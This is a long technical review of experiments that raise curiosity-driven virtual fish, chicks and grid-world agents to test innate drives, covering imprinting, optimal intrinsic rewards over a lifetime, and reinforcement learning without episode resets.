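The artificial fish differed from real fish in two ways. Real fish swam side by side as well as one behind the other, while artificial fish mostly kept their companions in front or behind, probably because they had one forward-facing camera instead of an eye on each side. When all its companions were on one side, an artificial fish was also more attracted to three than to one, whereas zebrafish respond equally to both, as the formula predicts. The artificial fish instead fit a rule that researchers had proposed for the three-spined stickleback.

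The match between checkpoints and days in a fish's life is only a convention. One "artificial day" is 100,000 steps, or less than three hours at ten steps a second, and it contains 100 resets. If McGraw and colleagues had trained the fish for twice as long and still saved twenty networks, each checkpoint would have stood for the same day but with twice as much experience. The comparison can therefore show that attraction grows steadily in both cases, but not that it grows at the same speed.

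The shape of the curve is partly due to the training schedule. Because the learning rate falls steadily to zero, the networks can hardly change between the last few checkpoints, so almost any measure would level off there. The artificial fish also kept the same body and camera throughout, while a real larva's eyes and muscles develop.

Virtual fish may also differ from real ones in the earliest days. Harpaz, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Experience-dependent modulation of collective behavior in larval zebrafish*, found that 7-day-old larvae turn away from their neighbours and keep slightly further apart than expected by chance. They summarize earlier work as showing that attraction starts to appear at around 14 days and is robust at 21. McGraw and colleagues describe their virtual fish as behaving randomly at first, with no stage of avoidance. If a drive is supposed to switch on at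 a certain age, a researcher has to decide how simulation steps correspond to days before the run, because otherwise almost any result can be made to fit.

### Raised among orange fish

The other study that McGraw and colleagues copied was by Engeszer, Ryan and Parichy (2004), who used normal striped zebrafish and mutants that lack dark stripes because of a change to one gene. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Zebrafish choose adult companions based on experience as juveniles* (2004), striped fish that grew up among unstriped ones preferred unstriped company as adults, and the reverse was also true. The review *Learning and memory in zebrafish larvae* reports that fish raised in isolation preferred neither pattern.

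In the virtual version, four orange fish grew up in one white cup and four blue fish in another. McGraw and colleagues then froze the networks and placed each fish alone between a shoal of eleven orange fish and a shoal of eleven blue fish. They ran 1,000 trials of 3,000 steps for each fish. The real fish had spent about 62 percent of their time with the familiar type, but most of the artificial fish spent almost all of their time with it. When the researchers put all eight artificial fish into one tank, the fish sorted themselves by colour.

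The artificial fish differed a good deal from one another. In an earlier version of the experiment, they spent an average of 85.9 percent of their time with the familiar colour (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2023, *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*). Five of the eight fish were above 90 percent, and the other three were between 55 and 63 percent. All eight had the same learning algorithm and equivalent surroundings, so the variation came from their random starting weights and from what happened to each in the cup. Anyone who compares two innate drives using one simulated individual for each could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the drive.

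In the 2024 experiment, fish raised alone had little or no preference in the same tests. Reducing the strength of the curiosity reward from 1 to 0.001 also weakened the preference. McGraw and colleagues suspect that the artificial fish were more sociable than real ones because they had no other needs. Real fish also have to eat and stay at the right temperature.

The virtual version had no cross-reared fish, which are raised entirely among fish of the other colour. In the real study, results from these fish ruled out an inborn preference for their own pattern. This control is less necessary in the simulation because nothing in the artificial fish's reward refers to its own colour.

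### Where the machines fell short of chicks

Virtual chicks did much worse when the Indiana group compared them directly with real ones. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) copied an experiment Wood published in 2013. The real chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in chambers with screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object they saw was a virtual one that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds.

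Pak and colleagues raised 312 artificial chicks in virtual copies of these chambers, using three kinds of curiosity reward and four rearing conditions. Training again lasted 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, and they froze the networks before testing. In the first test, each artificial chick could choose between the familiar object and a blank screen. Real chicks spent 88 percent of their time beside the object, and all of them imprinted. The artificial chicks averaged 59 percent, and only 37 percent of them imprinted. Their average varied with the curiosity reward, from 67 percent for a reward like the one Lee and colleagues used to 50 percent, which is chance, for one based on comparing new images with earlier ones.

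The harder test showed the familiar object from new angles, next to an unfamiliar object that was often closer, pixel for pixel, to the original view. Of the real chicks, 87 percent recognised their object across the new views, compared with 5 percent of the machines. Another 21 percent of the machines preferred the wrong object. Pak and colleagues suspect the problem lies in the parts of the network that handle memory, decisions and action. They don't think the visual part caused the failures, because similar networks can learn suitable features from the same surroundings.

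The object's movement might also help explain why imprinting was so much weaker here than in the 2021 experiment. Lee and colleagues' object wandered at random, so an agent could never predict it fully. The object in the chick chambers rocked to a fixed rhythm, and a curious agent might have learned the rhythm and lost interest. Pak and colleagues did not test this, and the two experiments differ in other ways. If this explanation is right, curiosity would make an infant attach more firmly to an erratic caregiver than to a calm and regular one, which would be strange in a model of attachment.

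### Freezing the network as a stand-in for a sensitive period

A sensitive period is less strict than a critical period, because an experience that comes later still has some effect, though a smaller or less lasting one. Standard artificial networks have neither kind of period, so what an agent experiences during a test may overwrite what it learned during rearing. To prevent this, McGraw and colleagues gradually slow learning and then freeze the weights, which they regard as "roughly analogous" to what happens in brains.

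Some evidence from real zebrafish supports the use of frozen networks. Parichy, Engeszer and colleagues (2007), in *Timing and plasticity of shoaling behaviour in the zebrafish, Danio rerio*, raised larvae with three companions of one colour pattern and tested which kind of shoal they preferred. They then housed some of the fish with companions of a different pattern and tested them again. The preference did not change, and a frozen network reproduces this stability well.

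The same study found that larvae shoal early but don't prefer one pattern over another until they are juveniles. McGraw and colleagues tested preferences only after training ended, so the simulations can't show whether a similar delay occurs. A steadily falling learning rate also gives the earliest experiences the most influence, whereas a real sensitive period may begin late.

Freezing the weights also stops far more learning than the end of a sensitive period does. In Byrnes's sketch of imprinting, only the detector for the mother stops changing, and the gosling goes on learning about everything else. A frozen artificial fish learns nothing more. Because it has no memory apart from its weights, it will respond to a given image in the same way, apart from chance, however many fish it has met since.

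Real fish are more flexible than that. Harpaz and colleagues kept 7-day-old larvae in groups of 5 or 20 for four hours and then moved them into groups of the other size. Larvae from crowded groups then swam closer to their neighbours than larvae without that experience, and larvae from sparse groups kept further apart. In a version with projected neighbours, the effect of 20 minutes of crowding lasted more than two hours, and about 50 minutes without neighbours reversed it. Zebrafish therefore seem to have both a lasting preference for a type of companion and a distance to neighbours that they continually adjust, and a network with a single learning rate can't produce both.

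This is a serious limitation for a simulated childhood, because a child whose network froze after it bonded with its mother could not learn a grandmother's habits or learn to stop crying for a caregiver who had grown tired of false alarms.

### What would happen if learning stayed on

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on the freezing. In their discussion of imprinting, they write that curiosity has to operate within a learning window, because if learning stays on, "the agents will continue to seek unpredictable experiences". In the 2023 paper, McGraw and colleagues apply this point to the choice of companions and predict that agents that never stop learning "will likely not develop a preference for in-group members".

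A curious agent gets less reward from companions the better it can predict them, so strangers are more rewarding. Suppose its prediction error is 0.1 for the familiar shoal and 1 for the strange shoal, and each visit to the strangers reduces that second error by 10%. The strangers remain more rewarding for 21 visits, and after the 22nd the two shoals are about equally rewarding. An agent that adapted perfectly to these rewards would prefer strangers at first and then become indifferent, but would never prefer the familiar shoal.

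A frozen fish may prefer its own group because its policy keeps a habit it formed while learning. Orange shapes were then the most surprising things in the cup, so the fish learned to approach them. It never saw a blue fish, and the habit may not extend to blue shapes. On this reading, the fish has no attachment to its companions, and the experiment measures how poorly a habit carries over to a new colour.

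Grouping itself doesn't seem to require freezing. In Lee and colleagues' first experiment, the agents spread out early in training and then drew together while they were still learning. McGraw and colleagues raised sixteen fish in a realistic ocean scene and measured the distances between them during training. The fish formed groups early, when the learning rate was still high. But they had no strangers to visit, and their companions were also changing as they learned, which probably kept them hard to predict. The claim about a learning window therefore applies mainly to a choice between familiar and unfamiliar company, and perhaps also to lives long enough for companions to become boring.

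Real chicks only partly fit the simple account of curiosity. After a short exposure to an object, they go through a phase of preferring something slightly different, much as a curious agent would. With further exposure, they lose this preference and come to strongly prefer the familiar object, whereas a curious agent would find it less rewarding.

Leaving learning on during a single preference trial would not test the prediction. McGraw and colleagues' program updates the networks every five episodes, or 5,000 steps, and a trial lasts only 3,000 steps, so the trial would end before the first update. Leaving learning on for all 1,000 trials would in effect rear the fish a second time, among fish of both colours and for 3 million steps instead of 2 million.

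To test the prediction, a researcher could save each fish at the end of rearing, freeze one copy, and let another keep learning at a chosen rate, since the original learning-rate schedule has reached zero by then. Both copies would then live with the orange and blue shoals while the researcher recorded their preferences over time. If the prediction is right, the learning copy should visit the strangers first and later stop preferring either shoal. If it still prefers its old companions after millions of steps, curiosity does not need a learning window. The fish in the shoals should also learn, because companions that always swim in the same way become predictable sooner.

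None of the Indiana papers reports such a run, and nobody else seems to have published one. Pak and colleagues mention lifelong learning only as something researchers might explore. More recent work with digital twins has concentrated on other questions. *Computational origins of shape perception*, from December 2025, is about how chicks come to see shapes. In a March 2026 talk, *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*, Samantha Wood presented the method as a way to settle how much knowledge is hardwired at birth.

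The closest experiment to the missing run comes from Stanford University. In *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023) placed a curious infant in a room with two balls and a caregiver that followed a fixed script. If the infant pointed at the caregiver, the caregiver played hide and seek. If the infant pointed at a ball, the caregiver rolled it to the infant if it was pink and threw it around the room if it was green. The infant learned for 20 million steps, and Doyle and colleagues recorded its behaviour throughout, but they reset the room every 2,000 steps.

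When the reward was prediction error, the infant started one of the games in 73 percent of episodes, nearly always the one with the pink ball. It spent most of the game hitting the ball back and forth between its own arms. Its world model never learned to predict the ball well, so the infant kept receiving reward. Doyle and colleagues call this an instance of the white noise problem, in which an agent gets stuck on something that stays unpredictable however long it watches.

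Two other rewards led to more varied play. One rewarded the infant when ten prediction models disagreed, and the other rewarded novelty. These infants started a game in 87 and 91 percent of episodes, respectively. The mix of games kept changing during training with the disagreement reward, but was fairly stable with the novelty reward. An infant can therefore keep learning without losing interest in its caregiver, at least over 20 million steps, and the type of curiosity reward makes a large difference. The infant never met a second caregiver, so the experiment didn't test whether it would prefer the familiar one.

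### Does company need a drive of its own?

Based on their fish experiments, McGraw and colleagues make the bold argument that evolution would not have needed special mechanisms for social behaviour if reinforcement learning and curiosity are enough to produce grouping and a preference for one's own group. In their view, animals with general learning abilities would have become social just by growing up near parents and siblings, the least predictable things a newborn sees. Doyle and colleagues likewise conclude that basic social interaction can arise without a social reward or a special module.

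Curiosity is an innate drive, so the claim is only that an animal doesn't need an innate drive aimed at other animals. McGraw and colleagues acknowledge they have shown that one set of mechanisms is sufficient, not that it is necessary. The claim of sufficiency looks weaker for chicks, because most of the curiosity-driven machines in those experiments failed to imprint.

Evidence from real newborns also counts against the bold conclusion. *Biological motion stimuli are attractive to medaka fish* reviews research that found that chicks hatched and raised in darkness already prefer biological motion, the pattern of movement typical of a living body. *Visual recognition of social signals by a tectothalamic neural circuit*, a 2022 paper on zebrafish, attributes group living to a basic social drive and identifies biological motion as a key trigger of shoaling. *Unsupervised strategies for naive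 animals*, published by Queen Mary University of London in February 2026, describes newborn chicks and turtles as having many weak, short-lived biases about sound, movement and colour. Together, these biases can help a chick find its mother before it has learned anything.

Zebrafish raised in isolation had no preference between striped and unstriped shoals, which shows that the preference for a pattern depends on experience. It does not show whether grouping itself depends on experience, because a fish can want company without caring what its companions look like. The result for the artificial fish raised alone was different, because they showed little sign of grouping at all.

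Whether curiosity draws an agent toward others may also depend on its body. McGraw and colleagues gave their fish only six combinations of moving and turning, and they list such simple bodies as a limitation. *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (2025) uses a more realistic swimmer with a motor at each of five joints. Sensorimotor AI's *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a video by Reece Keller, a researcher on the zebrafish project, in which a jointed swimmer with a standard prediction-error reward twitches on the spot and never approaches a nearby ball. The swimmer's own joint movements produce enough prediction error to keep it rewarded. A simulated infant with realistic limbs might ignore its mother for the same reason.

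Keller's group made its agent behave more like a real zebrafish by giving it a fixed memory of what the world is normally like. In Carnegie Mellon University's *What a virtual zebrafish can teach us about autonomous AI*, Keller takes the result as a sign that animal intelligence rests on "lots of biological priors". The work concerns exploration rather than social behaviour, but it suggests that generic curiosity needs more innate support than the controlled-rearing experiments with virtual fish imply.

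Curiosity can draw a simulated infant toward its mother or away from her, so a test of a social drive has to account for it. If an infant with a curiosity reward and a touch reward follows its mother everywhere, curiosity alone might explain this, so the researcher needs an otherwise identical infant without the touch reward. It would also help to raise both infants with a mother who moves predictably and a toy that tumbles at random. Curiosity should draw an infant to the toy, while the touch reward should draw it to the mother.

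A long run with learning left on could also separate the two drives. The curiosity reward for being near the mother should shrink as she becomes predictable, though it could persist if she keeps changing. The reward for touch stays constant. A test with frozen weights can't reveal this difference, because the infant's behaviour no longer responds to either reward.

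## Experiments that score a built-in reward over a whole lifetime

The chick and fish experiments start with a reward and record what develops under it. A researcher can instead decide what counts as a successful life and then search for the reward that produces one. This search has two levels. At the outer level, a program proposes a reward. At the inner level, a newborn agent learns under that reward for one life. The program then gives the whole life a single score, called its fitness, and proposes another reward.

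*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) writes the search as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, the best reward is

r* = arg max E[F(h)], taken over all r in R

R is the set of candidate rewards, and h is the full history of one agent's life with reward r in a randomly drawn world. F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over many worlds and lives. In the simulated nursery, R might contain a hundred strengths of the reward for touch, the worlds might be different households, and F might count the skills the infant has by the end.

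The agent never sees F and learns only from r. Its discount factor γ is not applied to the score, so a meal in the last hour of life counts as much as one in the first. *Learning and evolution* describes the same division in nature. Evolution has only one value per individual, the number of offspring, while the individual receives sensory information throughout its life. That information shows only very indirectly how well the individual is doing, but evolution may be able to turn it into a reward.

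### Inherited goals among predators

David Ackley and Michael Littman built the classic experiment of this kind in 1991. They published no code and left out many settings, so the precise figures here come from a reconstruction in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026). The world is a 100-by-100 grid with edible plants, predators, walls, and trees where agents can hide.

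Each agent inherits two small networks. The action network chooses moves and changes as the agent learns. The evaluation network rates the agent's current situation, and its weights stay the same for life. The reward is the change in the rating:

reward = rating now − rating one step ago

Suppose a step brings a plant closer and the evaluation network's rating rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The learning algorithm then makes that step more likely in similar situations. An agent whose evaluation network gave high ratings to predators would learn to approach them just as readily, and would probably die without offspring. The outer search needs no explicit score because agents that gather enough energy reproduce, with small mutations, and those that run out of energy or health die.

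Each agent lives one unbroken life on a grid it shares with many others. A full store of energy lasts for 333 moves, so an agent that finds no food dies young. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo stopped each run after 2,000 steps, whereas Ackley and Littman had followed some populations for more than three million.

In the reconstruction, populations that both learned and inherited their networks lasted 1,075 steps on average. Populations that learned without inheriting anything lasted 1,015, agents that walked at random lasted 864, and populations that inherited without learning lasted 837. Inheritance added only about 60 steps to learning alone, though 2,000 steps may allow too few generations for selection to do much. Replacing the neural networks with short lists of if-then rules added about 200 steps, so at least on this timescale, the form of the learner mattered more than whether it inherited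 its goals.

Ackley and Littman reported that in much longer runs, behaviour which agents at first had to learn, such as approaching plants, gradually became inborn. A good inborn action network could then shield a bad evaluation network from selection, because an agent that walks towards plants from birth does not need to value them. A drive that survives in an old population may therefore not be useful to the agents that have it.

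The agents in the reconstruction can see one another from up to four cells away, so they could in principle evolve a liking for company. It is unclear whether they did, because Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo measured survival and left interpreting the agents' behaviour for later.

### Why an agent might want water, or like opening boxes

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) replaced the evolving population with an exhaustive search. A single agent lived in a 6-by-6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Its life lasted 75,000 steps without episodes, about two hours at the nursery's pace of ten steps a second. Fitness was the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat.

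The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward that beat the best reward based only on eating also penalized thirst. But the range of useful penalties was narrow, and some rewards made the agent so keen to avoid thirst that it ate too little. Testing a social drive at only one strength could likewise miss a benefit that appears at another.

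Their other experiment gave the agent something like a childhood. Two boxes stood in corners of the grid, and food escaped from a box unless the agent opened it and ate on the very next step. In one version, the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a smaller penalty for the moment of opening a box (−0.01) than for being hungry at other times (−0.05). Under this reward, the agent spent the first half of its life playing with the boxes and started eating as soon as food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating still had to learn at that point how to get food from the boxes.

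If the experiment had stopped at step 10,000, all 54,000 rewards would have scored exactly zero. The agent could not have been playing in order to eat later, because its γ of 0.99 gives a meal 10,000 steps away a weight with 43 zeros after the decimal point. The foresight was built into the reward by the outer search, which compared rewards by their scores over a whole lifetime.

A temporary bonus for opening boxes might not have been enough. Singh and colleagues discuss shaping rewards, bonuses that speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Such a bonus has the same effect as giving the agent optimistic expectations at the start, which experience eventually corrects. It would have helped here only if its effect had lasted through the 10,000 steps without food. In a short test, an inborn expectation that boxes are good could look the same as a permanent liking for opening them.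 The same is true of an infant that expects comfort from faces and one that always finds faces rewarding.

In the 2010 article, the same group also found that a drive can succeed by making up for a weakness in the learner. An agent searched for worms in three short corridors. Whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor, out of sight. The agent planned as if its current view contained everything relevant, so it kept expecting worms where it had already eaten them. When rewarded only for eating, it ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate about 60. With the best reward, which mainly favoured actions it had not tried recently, the planning agent ate 409.

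An agent that remembered which corridors it had checked would have needed this restlessness much less. The experiment therefore supports the drive only for the learner it was tested with. In the nursery, a drive to visit people the infant hasn't seen for a while might score well simply because the infant's network tends to forget them.

### Worms or fish

A test that ends too early can be inconclusive, as in the boxes experiment, or misleading, as in a fishing experiment from Sorg's *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011). The fishing experiment also places a single agent on a 6-by-6 grid. One corner has an endless supply of worms and another has an endless supply of fish. A worm adds 0.04 to the agent's fitness and a fish adds 1. To catch a fish, the agent must pick up a worm and carry it around some barriers without eating it.

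The agent used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates of the discounted future reward for each action in each situation. Each experience moves one entry a tenth of the way towards a new estimate, as in the imprinting calculation earlier. On one step in ten, the agent made a random move to explore. Every life started with an empty table and ran without interruption. Sorg tried life lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, and for each length searched for the reward that gave the highest average fitness.

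| Length of life | Best reward for eating a worm | Best reward for eating a fish |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 steps | Slightly positive | Zero |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 steps | Strongly positive | Strongly negative |
| 26,000 steps or more | Strongly negative | Strongly positive |

The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. In shorter lives, a reward for fish makes no difference. In lives between that length and 26,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but would not live long enough to benefit, so the best reward keeps it away from fish. From 26,000 steps, the best reward penalizes eating worms, which stops the agent from settling for this easier food.

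A rough calculation shows why the switch comes where it does. An agent that sits beside the worms gains about 0.04 per step, or 1,040 over 26,000 steps. The fishing agent gains almost nothing for 12,000 steps and catches up at around 26,000, so it must earn about 1,040 in its last 14,000 steps. That is 0.074 per step, or a fish every 13 or 14 steps. For a life of T steps, the two totals are then

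worms: 0.04 × T

fish: 0.074 × (T − 12,000)

In a life of 20,000 steps, worms bring 800 and fish about 590, but in a life of 50,000 steps, worms bring 2,000 and fish about 2,800. A researcher who tested only the shorter life would reject a desire for fish and conclude that the agent should have an aversion to them, even though fish bring about 40 percent more than worms in the longer life.

Even when its reward was the true values of 0.04 and 1 plus the most helpful constant, the agent did not switch to fishing until lives reached about 40,000 steps. In longer lives, it scored about 450 less than an agent with the best reward. Sorg also found that an agent that made more random moves needed a longer life before fishing was worthwhile, because it was more likely to eat the worm by accident on the way. How long a life needs to be therefore depends on how quickly the agent learns.

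Sorg varied how long the agent had to learn, which is different from how often its world restarts. If a designer split a life of 50,000 steps into fifty episodes, returning the agent to its starting cell each time but letting it keep its table, the agent with the desire for fish should still win. The worms and fish never run out and nothing the agent does alters the grid, so each reset would interrupt at most one trip. If the designer also emptied the table each time, that agent would never learn to fish, and the one with the desire for worms would win. The fishing experiment is therefore strong evidence against short lives, but it gives little reason to distrust short episodes within a long life.

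### Lives made of episodes, and lives without them

Zheng, Oh and colleagues studied lives of this kind in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020). Each agent started with an untrained policy and lived through many episodes in a small grid world with no other agents. The world restarted with every episode, but the policy carried over. A neural network, whose memory also carried over, produced the reward, and the researchers adjusted that network over many lives to raise the total score of a whole life. The learned rewards encouraged more exploration early in life than later. When the value of objects in the world changed partway through life, the reward pushed the agent to explore again.

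Such a reward can depend on age and on what has happened so far, but the rule that produces it is fixed from birth. It still counts as an innate drive, though a researcher who tested it at only one age could easily misjudge it. Guo, Singh and Lewis let the reward function itself change in *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents*. Their agent faces a sequence of tasks in one finite life and reuses reward functions from earlier tasks to guide its behaviour in a new one.

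*Using adaptive intrinsic motivation in RL to model learning across development* (2024) removes the episodes. It argues that reinforcement learning describes animal behaviour well in brief, controlled experiments but does not readily explain how behaviour develops over a whole life. The proposed agent has one learner that works within a single life and another that works across lives and supplies the motivation. The agent moves from exploring to acting on habit, and it does better than several simple rules of thumb. *Can reinforcement learning model learning across development?* presents the same model to cognitive scientists. The model is about exploration and habit, so it bears on attachment or sympathy only indirectly. Still, if simulated infants also settle into habits, adding a drive late in life may have less effect than adding it at birth.

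### Rewards that evolve in company

*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) simulates a world in which other agents are central. Creatures called Ents live on a surface 20 metres square, where they eat plants and one another, grow, and reproduce in pairs. They can also give one another food they have processed, services such as grooming, skills, and coins they have found. Giving and receiving these things earns rewards, which are the closest thing to social drives in any of these experiments.

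The world never restarts, and no Ent can replay a choice. Each Ent has a limited lifespan, which injury or starvation can cut short. The simulation relies on survival instead of a fitness formula because, Bailey argues, nobody could write down a single measure of success for an animal in an ecosystem. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) takes a similar approach with agents that inherit mutated rewards, learn during life, reproduce, and die of age or hunger.

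An Ent inherits from its mother a weight for each kind of reward and an expectation of how much of that reward life will bring. It updates both numbers from its own experience and passes them on when it becomes a mother. Bailey's population gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but harmful, strengthened useful ones, and responded sensibly to new objects, all without outside intervention.

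This is an impressive result, but it is hard to use as a test of an innate drive. The inherited weights include what the mother has learned, which genes do not normally record, so they are more like a family tradition. The Ents also learn their behaviour collectively, so no Ent's childhood is entirely separate from the others'. The experiment shows how a population's motives can adjust to new conditions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of one fixed drive on one child.

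### From food to company

Some lessons from the worm and water experiments should also apply to social drives. Singh and colleagues argue in the 2009 paper that the best reward captures what stays the same across worlds, and that the agent learns the rest. Every agent in their grid needed water, but each had to find out where its own water was. Likewise, nearly every infant has a caregiver, but each has to learn its own caregiver's face. This is also a reason to search for rewards across many households, since a reward tuned to one mother may depend on her peculiarities.

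The choice between worms and fish may have a social parallel. Crying brings an infant some touch almost immediately, while a trusting relationship takes a long time to build but may bring much more. By the same reasoning, short lives should favour a drive for quick contact, and long lives a drive for lasting relationships. Resets would do more damage in the social case, because fishing skill survives in the agent's own table, while trust also depends on the nanny's memory.

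The value of a social drive also depends on what drives the other agents have. Suppose two children meet repeatedly, and at each meeting each child can choose to help the other, which loses the helper 1 and gains the other child 3. If neither child remembers anything, a search that scores one child at a time will discard the drive to help, because a child does better without it whatever its partner does. A search that gives both children the same drive and scores them together will keep it, because each child gains 2 per meeting when both help and nothing when neither does. Researchers don't have to choose between these searches in experiments with a single agent and a box.

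A partner's memory can change which child scores higher, even when the search scores one child at a time. Suppose the partner helps until the child first refuses to help in return, and never again. Over fifty meetings in one unbroken life, a child who always helps gains 100 and a child who never helps gains 3. If the program wipes the partner's memory after each meeting, the first child still gains 100, but the second gains 150. Both children live equally long and meet their partner equally often, so the change in which one scores higher is due only to the resets.

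Because the nursery's horizon is only ten seconds, a child without the drive to help would rarely learn to help for the sake of later benefits. The drive would have to make up for the short horizon, as the liking for boxes did.

None of these experiments varied the length of life and the memory of a partner separately. A grid as small as Sorg's would be enough to do this. A caregiver who comes at every call could replace the worms, and a playmate who shares only with those who have shared before could replace the fish. The researcher would run short and long lives, with and without restarts that wipe the playmate's memory, and search for the best reward in each of the four cases. If the best reward for long lives stayed the same whether or not the playmate remembered, episodes would be safe for testing at least that drive.

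## Experiments that remove resets from a single agent's training

Most of the grids in the lifetime experiments were so small that an agent moving at random would soon have found everything in them. In a larger world, an agent that is never reset can fail even if its reward is well designed, because it may never reach the place where the reward is. Researchers at the University of Alberta have removed resets from several learning tasks, and their results help explain when this happens.

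### What the end of a scene does

Ordinary training usually combines several events at the end of a scene. One of them takes place only inside the learning algorithm. Many algorithms train a critic, a network that estimates how much discounted reward will follow an action. On most steps the critic learns to match this target:

target = reward + γ × estimated value of the next situation

On the last step of an episode, the critic's target omits the estimated value of the next state, so the critic learns to predict no reward after that step. Resetting the body puts the infant back in the middle of the rug. Resetting the world returns the toys to the shelf and clears the caregiver's memory of the crying. A designer can do any of these three without the others.

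Body resets let the infant start again towards the caregiver from a useful place, and free it if it is stuck behind the sofa. They also make trials comparable, because differences in scores then come from the policy and chance, not from where the previous trial ended.

Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, first removed episode endings, then body resets. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for controlling simulated robots. SAC trains a policy to choose actions that the critic rates highly, with a bonus for behaving unpredictably. A number called the temperature sets the size of this bonus, and SAC normally adjusts it automatically.

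To make a continuing version, they never told the algorithm that an episode had ended. If a robot fell and the program stood it up again, the critic treated standing as simply the next situation after falling. They also kept a running average of the reward and subtracted it from each new reward:

new average = 0.9997 × old average + 0.0003 × latest reward

The critic then learns whether things are going better or worse than usual, which keeps its estimates from growing very large when the agent's life never ends.

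This version behaved oddly on Hopper, a one-legged robot that is supposed to hop forwards. The original reward gave 1 for every step without a fall, plus the robot's forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. In the episodic version, a fall ended the episode, so the robot got no further reward. In the continuing version, a fall lost the robot almost no reward, so it learned to dive forwards, fall and let the program stand it up again. In most runs its average reward was higher than the episodic agent's, but it collected less than 1,000 between resets, whereas standing still would have earned about 1,000.

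Farrahi and Mahmood removed the constant reward and added a penalty of 500 for each fall, after which the continuing version hopped as well as the episodic one. With similar changes to the rewards where necessary, it also did about as well on the other robots they tested. It was less sensitive to γ, especially when γ was close to 1, as it would have to be to give the nursery's infant a horizon of a day. Training could therefore do without episode endings fairly easily, as long as the program kept resetting the body.

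### A robot arm that stays where it stops

The body resets mattered much more on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints that has to touch a target. Farrahi and Mahmood gave it 100 points for each touch and nothing otherwise. The target moved only after a touch, and the arm's base could turn 3 radians either way before it hit a stop. In one condition the program returned the arm to its central position every 50 steps, or 20,000 times in a run of a million steps, and in the other it never did. Each condition had ten runs.

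Without the resets, most runs failed or learned much more slowly. The arm often stood still or pressed against its stop for long periods. Farrahi and Mahmood measured how much it explored by adding up the variances of each part of its state, such as a joint angle, over every 1,000 steps. The total was much lower without resets over the first 200,000 steps.

Farrahi and Mahmood then looked for the cause by removing or replacing parts of the algorithm. When they removed the bonus for unpredictability and replaced the critic with a new random network at every step, the arm kept hitting targets by accident. With a single random critic that never changed, it hit none in the second half of a 50,000-step run, and it did about as badly with a critic that learned normally. When they trained the policy only for unpredictability, without using the critic, the arm kept reaching targets. They conclude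 that the arm probably got stuck because the critic rated some situations far above others, and the policy learned to reach those situations and stay there.

The effects of the remedies fit this explanation but don't prove it. Penalising large movements hardly helped. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network and so evens out the critic's ratings, restored the lost performance on Reacher. It did the same for a four-legged robot that kept coming to rest against the walls of a corridor.

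The other successful remedy made the policy more random whenever progress stalled. Every 100 steps, the program compared the average reward with that of the previous 100. If it had not risen, the program set the temperature to 0.02 and stopped adjusting it. Automatic adjustment resumed once the reward rose again. This rule, with the same value of 0.02, made up for the missing resets in both simulated tasks. It also worked on a real robot arm that used a camera to keep a ball on a screen from falling below a line, although each condition on the arm had only one run. With layer normalization, the real arm went into an emergency stop early in every attempt.

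Farrahi and Mahmood also tried random network distillation, which rewards the agent for reaching novel situations, those that one of its networks cannot yet predict well. This recovered the lost performance, though more slowly than a combination of layer normalization and the temperature rule.

Removing body resets does not always cause this much trouble. SAC still learned without them on five other kinds of task with infrequent rewards, and the temperature rule failed on two, a maze and a balancing pole. Two-legged and one-legged walkers also learned, though the program still stood them up when they fell. There is good evidence that missing resets can stop an agent from exploring, but how often this happens depends on the task.

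### Dying without a new world

Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues (2025), in *The Cell Must Go On*, introduce a harder test, AgarCL, based on the online game Agar.io. The agent is a round cell in a dish with eight other cells, which follow fixed rules. It grows by eating pellets and smaller cells, and larger cells can eat it. Its reward at each step is the change in its mass. As it grows, it moves more slowly and sees more of the dish, so the problem it has to solve changes as it succeeds.

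When another cell eats the agent, only the agent's body resets. It loses all the mass it had gained and immediately returns with its starting mass of 25. The rest of the world continues, so the cell that ate it keeps the extra mass and may be large enough to eat it again.

Mohamed and colleagues trained three standard algorithms for 160 million frames, with ten runs each, and none learned to play the game well. DQN, which learns the value of each action, finished with a score of 4. PPO, which improves its policy in small steps, scored 8, and SAC scored 22. Random movement scored 0.06.

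To find out what made it so hard, they built smaller games with only pellets in them, and ran each with and without resets. In some games the pellets lay along a square path, and in others they were scattered over the whole dish. The table gives PPO's score as a percentage of a human player's, for agents that started small.

| Game | With resets | Without resets |
|---|---|---|
| Path, constant mass | 86% | 48% |
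| Path, mass shrinks over time | 58% | 0% |
| Scattered pellets, constant mass | 14% | 96% |
| Scattered pellets, mass shrinks over time | 41% | 56% |

Removing the resets greatly reduced performance on the path. An agent that strays and loses sight of the pellets has to find them again by itself, whereas a reset would have put it back beside them. DQN did better in the easiest version, scoring 619 points to a human's 700, but it scored zero when mass shrank over time.

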